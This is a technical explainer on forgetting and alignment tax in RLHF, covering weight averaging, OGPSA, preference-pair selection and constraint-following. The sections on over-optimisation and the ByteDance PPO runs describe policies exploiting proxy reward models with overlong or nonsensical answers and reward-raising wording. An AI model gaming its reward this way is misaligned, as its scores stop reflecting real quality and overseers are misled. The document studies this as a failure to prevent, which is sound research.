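A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported almost the opposite result for large models. The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using PPO with a learned reward model (which they call a preference model) but without mixing in pretraining text during PPO. They averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and TriviaQA (general knowledge questions). RLHF lowered the accuracy of small models, a loss the paper calls "severe 'alignment taxes'".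 The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt had no worked examples and about the same when it did.

Bai and colleagues suggest that large models are less prone to forgetting, and cite earlier research that found this. But size alone cannot explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's results differ. OpenAI's largest model was more than three times the size of Anthropic's, yet its scores fell more than those of OpenAI's smaller models on all four benchmarks when the prompt included worked examples.

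The choice of benchmarks explains more of the difference. Anthropic used only one of OpenAI's four benchmarks, HellaSwag. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice, whereas OpenAI's biggest losses came on tests that require a written answer. TriviaQA, which also requires a written answer, was the only test on which RLHF failed to help Anthropic's large models when they were given no worked examples. The two sets of results are therefore closer than their main findings suggest.

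Scores also depend on the format of the prompt. Bai and colleagues found that listing the possible answers to multiple-choice questions in the prompt raised large models' scores and lowered small models' scores. They also warn that reinforcement learning narrows a model's range of outputs so much that every valid answer to a rigidly formatted test may be improbable. A low score on such a test is therefore poor evidence of what the model knows. In one test of gender bias, their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as plain models to complete a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word.

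The same caution applies to gains in benchmark scores. RLHF improved the scores of Anthropic's large coding models on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, but giving the original models a suitable prompt with a few code examples worked slightly better than RLHF. RLHF may therefore have made an existing ability easier to bring out instead of adding a new one.

Unlike OpenAI's, Anthropic's training also had no separate stage of SFT on human-written answers. Instead, the starting models had learned to behave as if the example conversations from Askell and colleagues were in their prompt. Half of the text for this step came from the pretraining data, which resembles a mild form of rehearsal before PPO. The KL penalty was probably not what protected the large models. Its weight was 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually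 lowered the reward by less than 0.1. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be entirely unnecessary.

The size of the reward model is another possible explanation. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter policy learned from a reward model with only 6 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models were harder to exploit. If a small reward model makes more mistakes about a larger policy's outputs, the damage could increase with the policy's size, as it did at OpenAI. But neither group tested this on the benchmarks, and OpenAI found in early experiments that 6-billion-parameter reward models produced PPO models as strong as those trained with larger reward models.

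Anthropic's small models may also have been at a disadvantage for a reason other than size. Almost all the human comparisons were of outputs from 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference models had been trained on little text like that of the small ones. Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the pattern. An experiment could settle the matter by training models of several sizes, each on comparisons of its own outputs, and testing all of them on both sets of benchmarks.

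### Rehearsing demonstrations instead of web text

Mixing in pretraining text protects what a model learned from the web, but it does less for skills learned during SFT, which RLHF can also damage. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu et al., 2024) describes this problem in a chat service run by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. When asked who it was, the model correctly answered "ChatGLM" after SFT, but "an AI assistant" after RLHF. It also began to produce invalid JSON, a data format that another program may be unable to read if one bracket is missing.

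They offer two explanations. The RLHF prompts differed from the SFT data and so exercised different skills, and the reward model may have been unable to judge such fine details. The second is plausible because the reward model for the 32-billion-parameter version agreed with human choices only about 65% of the time on test data. A missing bracket can make an answer unusable by a program while barely changing its score from a model that rates general quality.

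Hou and colleagues' solution resembles PPO-ptx but uses different text. At each step, they combine the RLHF loss with an ordinary next-token loss on a small number of human-written prompts and answers for particular tasks. This trains the model on exactly the skills the developers want to keep. But the developers have to know which skills are at risk and have examples of them, whereas random web text covers many abilities that nobody has thought to test.

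Their evidence for the remedy is weak because they report no comparison between training with and without the extra loss. The finished system did improve overall. Human judges preferred the 32-billion-parameter PPO model to its SFT version in 30% of comparisons, preferred the SFT version in 15%, and called the rest ties. On AlignBench, a Chinese test that GPT-4 marks out of 10, the average rose from 6.37 to 6.75, although the mark for professional knowledge fell from 7.47 to 7.27. Average answer length also grew from 306 to 380 tokens, and Hou and colleagues caution that GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher marks.

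Adding demonstrations to the RLHF stage is a step towards training on demonstrations and preferences jointly. To illustrate the argument for joint training, suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss is w² on the demonstrations and (w − 1)² on the preferences. Training on the demonstrations first brings w to 0. Training on the preferences afterwards moves w to 1, which raises the loss on the demonstrations from 0 to 1. Training on both at once, with equal importance, brings w to 0.5, where each loss is 0.25. The losses then add up to 0.5, half the total after the two separate stages.

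This makes the model fit the preferences less well, and developers have to choose how much importance to give each part. A real model has billions of weights, so some settings may satisfy both goals almost fully. Joint training searches for such settings. A separate preference stage can move the model away from them, because its loss does not measure how well the model fits the demonstrations, except indirectly through a KL penalty.

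Rehearsal in any form needs suitable text and extra computation. Averaging the weights of the models from before and after RLHF needs no additional training text. Developers can also choose the preference data more carefully, as Kim and colleagues did in their DPO experiments.

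## OpenLLaMA-3B: forgetting measured against reward, and weight averaging as a remedy

Weight averaging needs no further training and no extra text. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared it with most of the remedies for forgetting in use at the time. The main model was OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's Llama with 3 billion parameters. It took little compute to train, and its public pretraining data made it possible to test replay (mixing pretraining text back into training). The model is small and dates from 2023, so how much ability it lost is a poor guide to current models. The comparison of remedies is more useful today, because it records how much reward was lost with each one as well as how much ability was preserved.

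### What fell as reward rose

Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They then applied best-of-n fine-tuning, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and a learned reward model. In each of ten rounds, the current model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on those answers. The objective has no KL penalty, so it does not limit how far the model drifts over the rounds.

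The tests measured reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), French-to-English translation and "common sense". The "common sense" tests were all multiple choice, with science questions (ARC), questions about everyday physical tasks (PIQA) and exam questions about a passage (RACE). Lin and colleagues measured every decline against the SFT model's scores, so the declines don't include any damage done by SFT.

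Reading comprehension and translation fell throughout training, while common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell. In the charts in the EMNLP version of the paper (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024), as reward climbed from about 5 to about 6.75, reading comprehension stayed between roughly 17 and 11 F1, translation between roughly 30 and 5 BLEU, and common-sense accuracy between about 53.8% and 54.8%. These ranges come from the charts' axes, so they show the most each score could have changed, not its exact start and end values.

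Common-sense scores therefore rise and fall within a range of about one percentage point, which is too little to count as forgetting. InstructGPT showed a similar pattern, with small losses on multiple-choice tests and large losses on tests that require a written answer. Even the best reading score is very low, at about 17 F1. A model trained on ChatGPT conversations probably answers in full sentences, which lowers F1, so part of the later drop may also be a change of style. The fall of up to 25 BLEU in translation is harder to explain by wordiness alone. Lin and colleagues did not test whether a different prompt would have restored translation quality.

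The reward scale needs similar caution because it shows scores from a learned reward model, and no human raters judged OpenLLaMA's answers. Some of the increase towards the end of training could be over-optimisation.

### How to compare remedies fairly

A remedy can prevent forgetting simply by preventing learning, as a very strong penalty on changing the model would. Lin and colleagues therefore plotted each result as a point, with reward on one axis and a benchmark score on the other. One result beats another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. The results that no other result beats form the trade-off frontier, or Pareto front.

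Suppose, with invented numbers, that remedy A reaches a reward of 6.5 and a reading score of 15. Remedy B reaches 6.0 and 15, so A beats it. Remedy C reaches 6.0 and 16, so neither A nor C beats the other, because A has the higher reward and C the higher reading score. To compare A with C, a researcher would adjust A's strength until its reward is also 6.0 and then check whether its reading score is above 16. A fair comparison therefore needs a curve of reading score against reward for each remedy.

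| Remedy | How it works | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps the model from an earlier round | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
| Weight penalty | Subtracts a cost for moving away from the starting weights | Five strengths for each of two distance measures |
| LoRA | Trains only small matrices added to the original weights | Ranks (matrix sizes) from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Penalises differences from the starting model's output probabilities | Three strengths |
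| Replay | Adds pretraining text | 0.25 to 4 times the RLHF data |
| KL penalty (with PPO) | Penalises drift in the policy's own outputs | β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Weight averaging | Mixes the weights from before and after RLHF | Shares from 0 to 1 |

All the remedies reduced forgetting, generally at the expense of some reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off between the two than nearly all the others. Lin and colleagues tested the remedies that act during training by fine-tuning the starting model on the best answers from a finished run, with each remedy applied, instead of repeating the ten rounds. This gave each remedy similar data, but it did not test how the remedy would have changed the answers the model generated over those rounds.

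The KL penalty did poorly here, as it had at OpenAI. A larger penalty in PPO recovered part of the lost ability, but weight averaging gave much more reward for the same reading score. PPO also limited the comparison, because training collapsed before reward peaked when β was below 0.05. This held across more than 20 runs. The collapsing models suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences.

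Replay used the original pretraining text, but it did better than averaging only on reading comprehension and did worse on common sense and translation. The RLHF data contained 400 million tokens, so replay at four times that amount used 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the full pretraining set. That is about 0.13%, although the paper gives figures of 0.01% and 0.03%. Lin and colleagues argue that a random sample this small contains too little text relevant to some abilities. This is plausible for translation, since passages that pair French with English are presumably rare in a random sample.

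The test may still have underestimated replay. OpenAI's PPO-ptx also gave the pretraining gradient extra weight. Lin and colleagues varied only the amount of pretraining text and stopped at four times the RLHF data, so they may not have reached the strength at which replay works best. More replay would also have required more computation during training, whereas averaging happens after training.

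### Why mixing weights can beat a straight exchange

The averaged model is

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

where θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF, θ for the weights after it, and α for the share taken from the RLHF model. The calculation applies to each weight separately. If a weight was 0.20 before RLHF and 0.30 after it, an equal mixture sets it to 0.25. The result is one ordinary model, which costs no more to run than either of the originals. A developer can try many values of α on a finished model, whereas a new KL penalty requires a new training run.

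The earlier example of a model with a single weight shows how averaging can help. Training on the preferences moved w from 0 to 1, which worsened performance on the demonstrations. Averaging the two values gives 0.5, the same value that joint training reaches. This keeps three quarters of the improvement on the preferences and undoes three quarters of the harm to performance on the demonstrations. A real network's loss is not this simple, and averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a model that outputs nonsense. Averaging has a better chance here because RLHF started from θ₀ and moved the weights only a limited distance.

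Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces forgetting without hurting reward. Under their formula, that mixture would contain only 20% of the RLHF model. However, their charts suggest that α in the experiments was the share of the starting SFT model. Rewards are between about 6.6 and 7.0 for α from 0.2 to 0.4, close to the top of the scale in any of their charts, and a mixture made mostly of the SFT model would be unlikely to score so well. The recommended mixture is therefore probably 80% RLHF model and 20% SFT model, but it would be safer to test both versions.

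### Shared features and different layers

To explain why averaging works, Lin and colleagues use a simplified classifier that relies on many weak features, each of which fails with probability p. Two models use n features each and have m of them in common. If their tasks are the same, the accuracy of each model is F((1 − p) · √n), where F is a function that rises with its argument. Averaging the models multiplies that argument by

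√(2n / (n + m))

This factor is about 1.41 if the models share no features, 1.15 if they share half, and exactly 1 if they share all. Averaging therefore gives the classifier more varied features, which are less likely to fail together. If the tasks have nothing in common, the other model's features carry no useful information, so this benefit disappears.

This classifier result applies to language models only by analogy. The mathematics covers a single layer that sorts inputs into classes, while OpenLLaMA has 26 layers and writes text. The mathematics also compares identical tasks with completely separate ones, while answering users and translating French partly overlap. RLHF starts from θ₀, so the two models probably share most of their features, in which case the formula predicts only a small gain.

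If this explanation is right, averaging should help most in the early layers, which tend to represent basic properties, such as word meaning, that many tasks need. Lin and colleagues tested this by dividing the model into an input part (layers 1 to 8), a middle part (9 to 17) and an output part (18 to 26), and averaging one part at a time. Averaging only the input part raised both reading comprehension and reward. The same happened with models trained with PPO and DPO.

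That result fits the theory, but it has a simpler possible explanation. RLHF may have changed the input layers in ways that barely raised reward and did some harm to the model's other abilities. Undoing part of that change would increase reward and reduce forgetting, whether or not the models had learned different features. Replacing RLHF's changes to the input layers with random changes of the same size, and then averaging those away, would help distinguish the two explanations.

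The different behaviour of the layers led to a refined method, heterogeneous model averaging (HMA). It gives each part its own share,

θ_avg[k] = (1 − α_k) · θ₀[k] + α_k · θ[k]

and keeps the mean of the shares fixed, so that the amount of averaging stays comparable with the simple version. The developer then looks for the shares that give the highest reward. A direct search would be another reinforcement learning problem. Lin and colleagues instead took about 2,000 high-reward answers from the RLHF model and adjusted the shares to make those answers as probable as possible.

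HMA had a slightly better trade-off between reward and forgetting than simple averaging for best-of-n fine-tuning, PPO and DPO. Dividing the model into three parts worked better than six or nine. With more parts, reward rose further but reading comprehension fell, probably because the additional shares fit the reward too closely. Lin and colleagues saw a related problem with AdaMerging, a method that sets a share for every layer using labelled examples of one task. After they tuned it on reading comprehension, it did badly on common sense. HMA needs only the RLHF data, so a developer can use it without knowing in advance which abilities are at risk.

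### Checks with other methods and larger models

The DPO results show why it helps to plot forgetting against reward. In Lin and colleagues' charts, the DPO model's reading scores stay above about 15, while those for PPO and best-of-n fine-tuning fall as low as 10 or 11. But DPO's reward reaches only about 6.5, while the others approach 7. Best-of-n fine-tuning had the better trade-off between reward and forgetting, although DPO would look safer if only the losses were compared. Lin and colleagues add that the comparison was unfair to DPO, which does not train on the reward model's scores.

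They also applied HMA to two public 7-billion-parameter models. Zephyr-7B-β is a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma is based on a Google model. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 8.10% | 9.32% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
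| Common sense | 66.34% | 66.55% | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, so averaging did not reduce the measured quality of these models. The gains are small, though. An increase of 1.22 points on AlpacaEval corresponds to about ten of its 805 prompts. The GPT-4 test also left out simple averaging, so it does not show whether separate shares for each part work better than a single share. A second test with PairRM, a public preference model, included simple averaging, and HMA did better on Zephyr-7B-β. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that HMA reduces the alignment tax without eliminating it.

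### Averaging inside the training loop

Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues published in 2023, keeps a running average of the policy's weights during training. At intervals, it replaces the policy with that average and restarts the average from the initial model. Lin and colleagues tested a moving average based on this work and found that it did worse than simple averaging after training.

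Two methods from 2024 took the idea further. WARP trains several policies with RLHF, using a running average of each policy as the reference for its KL penalty. It then merges the policies and moves the result part of the way back towards the starting model, and the cycle can repeat from there. Online merging optimisers combine the gradient at each update with the difference between the SFT model and the pretrained model, which steers training towards updates that agree with the changes made during SFT.

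### Removing the conflicting part of each update

Weight averaging reverses some of a model's changes after training, including useful ones. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the harmful changes during training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. None of these runs used a learned reward model.

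Their method, OGPSA, compares two kinds of gradient. One is the gradient of the safety loss, which training would normally follow. The others come from small reference datasets for abilities worth keeping, in this case helpfulness and truthfulness. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss on a reference dataset changes by approximately ⟨g_ref, Δθ⟩, the inner product of its gradient with the change. If the two are at right angles, the inner product is zero and the reference loss stays about the same. OGPSA therefore subtracts from the safety gradient every component that lies along a reference gradient:

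g_new = g_safe − U(Uᵀ g_safe)

Here U holds perpendicular unit vectors that span the reference gradients.

If a two-weight model has a safety gradient of (−3, 4) and a reference gradient of (1, 0), an ordinary step of size 0.01 lowers the safety loss by about 0.25 but raises the reference loss by about 0.03. OGPSA removes the first component of the safety gradient and follows (0, 4), which lowers the safety loss by about 0.16 and hardly changes the reference loss. If the safety gradient had been (3, 4), the ordinary step would have lowered both losses, but OGPSA would still have removed the first component. It therefore also gives up changes that would have helped the reference task.

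Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with weight averaging, LoRA, and replay that mixed in 10,000 general chat examples. The table shows their results for SFT followed by DPO. It gives one plain average of their four safety scores and another of their six scores for knowledge, instruction-following and other general abilities.

| Method | Qwen: safety | Qwen: general | Llama: safety | Llama: general |
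|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| with weight averaging | 77.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 48.2 |
| with LoRA | 89.2 | 42.9 | 80.1 | 32.8 |
| with general data | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| with OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

For Qwen, OGPSA beat averaging and replay on both safety and general ability. For Llama, averaging preserved slightly more general ability than OGPSA but scored seven points lower on safety. Ordinary training most damaged the models' ability to follow checkable instructions. Qwen's IFEval score fell from 64.3 to 51.9, while OGPSA kept it at 64.0. LoRA did far worse than ordinary training, with an IFEval score of 29.4 for Qwen and 16.8 for Llama, so training fewer parameters does not necessarily prevent forgetting.

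These results weaken the case that averaging reduces forgetting with little loss of what training added, but they don't overturn it. Sun and colleagues report one setting for each method, and the averaged models might have kept more safety if the average had given more weight to the trained model. Curves like those for OpenLLaMA would show whether that is so.

Sun and colleagues' headline figure also makes OGPSA's advantage look clearer than it is. For Qwen, they report an average gain of 42.74% with OGPSA and 33.98% without it. These numbers match the mean of the relative changes on ten benchmarks, which gives great weight to tests with very low starting scores. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Qwen answered 0.53% correctly after ordinary training and 3.03% after training with OGPSA. This 2.5-point difference accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points between the headline figures.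 Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores.

OGPSA directly protects only the abilities that its reference data exercises. In the DPO experiments on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 1.57% without OGPSA, 1.94% with reference data about helpfulness, 3.17% with data about truthfulness, and 3.35% with both. The reference gradients also go out of date as the weights change. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, the SimpleQA score was 1.50%, so they recomputed them every five steps for DPO and every 30 for SFT.

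This extra work increased SFT time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in general data took 4 hours 5 minutes and used almost six times as many tokens as OGPSA. The same projection could in principle work with PPO and a learned reward model, but Sun and colleagues tested only SFT and DPO. PPO's gradients are noisier, and a policy that exploits a reward model's errors could do so in directions that do not affect the reference losses.

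### Choosing preference pairs that do less damage

Kim and colleagues change the training data rather than the algorithm. Their experiments also use DPO without a learned reward model. They score each pair's risk by the reference model's existing preference between the two answers, which mattered most at the extreme. Training on the fifth of the pairs with the highest risk scores lowered general ability by 3.48 points, compared with 0.08 points for the lowest-risk fifth, and the model also learned less about preferences.

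Kim and colleagues add two other measures. One is the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a large difference in length can dominate the DPO loss even if it has little to do with quality. General ability fell by 0.38 points after training on the pairs with the most similar lengths and by 2.19 points after training on the least similar. The other measure is how much vocabulary a pair shares with general benchmark data. They expected shared vocabulary to interfere with existing abilities, but the most similar pairs caused slightly less forgetting than the least similar ones (0.85 points against 0.95). The model did learn less about preferences from the most similar pairs, gaining 1.67 points instead of 3.80.

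Their selection method, BALIGN, adds the three measures into one risk score and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk. The table gives, in points, the loss of general ability and then the gain in preference accuracy from training on Anthropic's comparisons.

| Training data | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.35; 3.76 | 5.42; 8.67 | 2.31; 3.33 | 1.49; 8.06 |
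| Random 5% | 2.09; 3.16 | 1.08; 7.00 | 1.13; 1.92 | 0.70; 3.46 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.86; 4.61 | 0.93; 10.82 | 0.38; 3.39 | 0.13; 8.37 |

BALIGN beats training on all the pairs on both measures in every column, but much of the reduction in forgetting comes from using less data. For Llama, training on a random 5% of the pairs achieves about three quarters of the reduction on helpfulness and nearly all of it on harmlessness. The full helpfulness set has 43,835 pairs, and Kim and colleagues trained for three passes in batches of 128, which is about 1,000 updates for the full set and about 50 for a 5% sample. Training on a random sample therefore works much like early stopping, and a run on all the data that stopped after 50 updates would be a useful comparison.

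Careful selection more clearly improves preference accuracy, which was higher than with a random sample in all four cases. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. It does not measure whether people would prefer the answers the model writes.

BALIGN's advantage over a random sample in general ability is less certain. For Llama on helpfulness, it is 1.23 points on an average of five benchmarks. Most of that comes from HumanEval, where the model trained on BALIGN's selection solved nine more of the 164 programming problems. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, training on all the pairs lowered Llama's score from 80.6 to 70.7. The score was 80.2 after training on the random sample and 78.5 after training on BALIGN's selection.

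## Following explicit constraints when the reward model cannot check them

When Kim and colleagues trained Llama on every helpfulness pair with DPO, which uses no separate reward model, its IFEval score fell by ten points. Using a learned reward model adds another reason to expect such losses, because it gives one score for how good an answer seems overall, and nothing in its training requires it to count words or check for bullet points.

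### How an appealing answer can beat a compliant one

Suppose a user asks why leaves turn yellow in autumn and wants the answer in under 100 words. Candidate A explains in 85 words that the green pigment breaks down and yellow pigments become visible. Candidate B takes 160 words because it also covers red leaves and how trees recover nutrients. The scores below are invented, and a real reward model would output only the total.

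| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 85 words | 160 words |
| Score for clarity and detail | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Deduction for breaking the limit | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.2 | 2.0 |

B scores 0.8 points higher than A, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 69% of raters would choose it. If A and B were the only possible answers and the starting model wrote A 90% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would write A only 0.3% of the time. At β = 1 it would still write A 80% of the time.

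If the deduction were 1.5 points instead of 0.3, A would lead by 0.4 points, and the same training at β = 0.1 would raise its share from 90% to 99.8%. A learned reward can therefore improve or damage constraint-following, depending on whether it deducts more for breaking the constraint than it adds for the extra material.

The deduction for exceeding a word limit will probably be small if few of the comparisons used to train the reward model involved explicit limits, or if raters didn't count words. By contrast, the reward model has plenty of data from which to learn to reward extra detail. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report on how Amazon researchers trained an open model, gives average answer lengths for three public sets of preference pairs. In Arena Human Preference, the chosen answers averaged 1,055 tokens and the rejected ones 624. The gap was smaller in HelpSteer3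 (439 against 373) and in Anthropic's comparisons (79 against 73). Longer answers often contain more useful information, so these averages don't prove that raters are biased. But a reward model trained on such pairs can learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality, even when the user has set a limit.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a reward model's errors can do more harm as training continues. Tracking true quality throughout training would take too many human ratings, so they replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90%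 of these pairs. They then optimised GPT-3 models, mostly one with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, which they usually ran without a KL penalty.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fit the average gold score R:

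best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples per answer. The gold score there is one standard deviation higher than at the start. With 22,000 samples, the divergence is 9 and the gain is only 0.75, so the extra computation would make the answers worse. For PPO, the same calculation puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1).

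Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000. The PPO formula can't hold for very small changes because its slope at zero is infinite.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one that scored highest on a 12-million-parameter proxy was the correct answer, "A sponge", with 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100, it was a longer, nonsensical sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole with a gold score of 0.55, so a single question need not follow the averaged curve.

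Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In other experiments, they saw policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones. Random noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, true quality would still rise by an average of half a point for each extra point of proxy score.

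A KL penalty raised the proxy score for a given divergence but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues' curves may miss damage to explicit constraints, because the gold model is itself a learned reward model. If that model's scores don't reflect word limits, a policy that breaks every limit can still appear to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want.

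DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, with the same rise and fall, even though they have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the PPO curve to their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

### A large PPO run that peaked and declined

Gao and colleagues experimented with models that are now old and small, but Lambert describes the same rise and fall as typical of RLHF runs. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw it at ByteDance when they trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters with PPO, as they report in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

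Verifiers provided some of their reward by testing answers directly, for example by running code. For other tasks, a generative reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct solution. For the rest, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model chose the best of several answers from the SFT model as the reference. Instruction-following tasks presumably used this second kind of reference.

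Shen and colleagues first added five million new prompts to the million they already had, but overall performance did not improve. The test score peaked at around 3,500 steps and then fell. They report that mathematics, creative tasks and instruction following all improved and then deteriorated, as the model learned patterns of wording that raised its reward without improving its answers. About 90% of the new prompts received scores above 0.5, which should have meant that the policy's answers were better than the reference answers. When Shen and colleagues read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse.

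Tasks with verifiers improved throughout training. Tasks with a known solution as the reference improved until about step 2,800 before declining, and those without one until about step 2,100. This suggests that training helps for longer when the reward is more reliable, but the groups also contained different kinds of task, some of which may have had more room for improvement. Shen and colleagues also contradict themselves about mathematics, saying elsewhere that its scores rose steadily throughout the run.

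They kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, reasoning that a high score was often a sign of exploitation. They also trained on coding prompts first, then added mathematics, and only later used the full mixture. The table compares the result with PPO on the original million prompts, using the harder of their two test sets.

| Test | Original PPO | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
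| 25B model: instruction following | 26.5 | 27.3 |
| 25B model: overall | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| 150B model: instruction following | 36.3 | 36.4 |
| 150B model: STEM | 28.0 | 31.9 |
| 150B model: coding | 48.5 | 50.7 |
| 150B model: overall | 34.0 | 35.4 |

The larger model improved most clearly in science, mathematics and coding. Human raters' scores for its instruction following rose only from 46.7 to 48.3, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39). Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% lowered overall performance.

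### Rufus-Air: leaving constraints out of the learned-reward stage

Chang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by not using the learned reward model for constraints. They trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token, in eight stages. In the last stage, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scored the policy's answers, and GRPO updated the policy. A length penalty lowered the scores of overlong answers.

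Chang and colleagues tried several sets of prompts before settling on one. Training on all the prompts from Anthropic's comparisons noticeably harmed coding and instruction following. Training on prompts from HelpSteer3, which are broader and more complex, raised the reward slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They also ruled out prompts about instruction following and tool use, because the reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer met complex constraints. They give no figures for any of these failures.

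The final run used the 75,815 Anthropic prompts left after filtering out examples with missing, empty or broken answers. On Arena-Hard v2, in which Claude Sonnet 4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The IFBench score barely changed, from 80.0 to 80.7.

This shows that a learned reward need not damage constraint-following in a model that is already good at it. It doesn't show which precaution mattered, because the run stopped after only 29 iterations, used a length penalty and trained on filtered prompts. If few of those prompts set explicit constraints, the reward model also had few chances to score an answer highly when it broke one.

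### Runs in which constraint-following improved

Even without such precautions, preference training can leave IFEval scores level or slightly higher. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with several methods, using LoRA and one pass over the data. DPO used 10,000 preference pairs. REINFORCE++, a refined form of REINFORCE, used 10,000 prompts and a reward from PairRM, a learned model with 0.4 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, GPT-4o marked the answers out of 10.

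| Model | Learned reward model? | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 52.7 | 7.41 |
| SFT | No | 52.3 | 6.71 |
| DPO | No | 54.9 | 7.08 |
| REINFORCE++ | Yes | 53.8 | 7.35 |

The REINFORCE++ gain of 1.1 points amounts to only about six of IFEval's 541 prompts, and results varied by 0.7 points between random seeds. DPO's gain of 2.2 points is more convincing. In both cases, IFEval scores rose and general quality scores fell, which is the opposite of what the leaf example would predict.

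These results are compatible with the declines elsewhere. A light run over 10,000 prompts may end well before the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, and Shen and colleagues also saw instruction following improve before it deteriorated. The starting model matters too, because Mistral met all the constraints in barely half the prompts and so had many mistakes to correct, whereas Kim and colleagues' Llama started much higher and its score had further to fall. The starting score can't be the whole explanation, because DPO raised Tülu 3's score by eight points from a fairly high start. The preference data probably explains some of the rest, because pairs in which the chosen answer also obeys the instructions teach the model to obey them.

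### Length penalties

The simplest remedy for long answers is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every word. A penalty of 0.02 per word would lower candidate A's score from 1.2 to −0.5 and candidate B's from 2.0 to −1.2, so A would win. But because the penalty is the same for every prompt, it trains the model to be brief rather than to follow the requested length, and it rewards answers that are too short when the user asks for at least 400 words.

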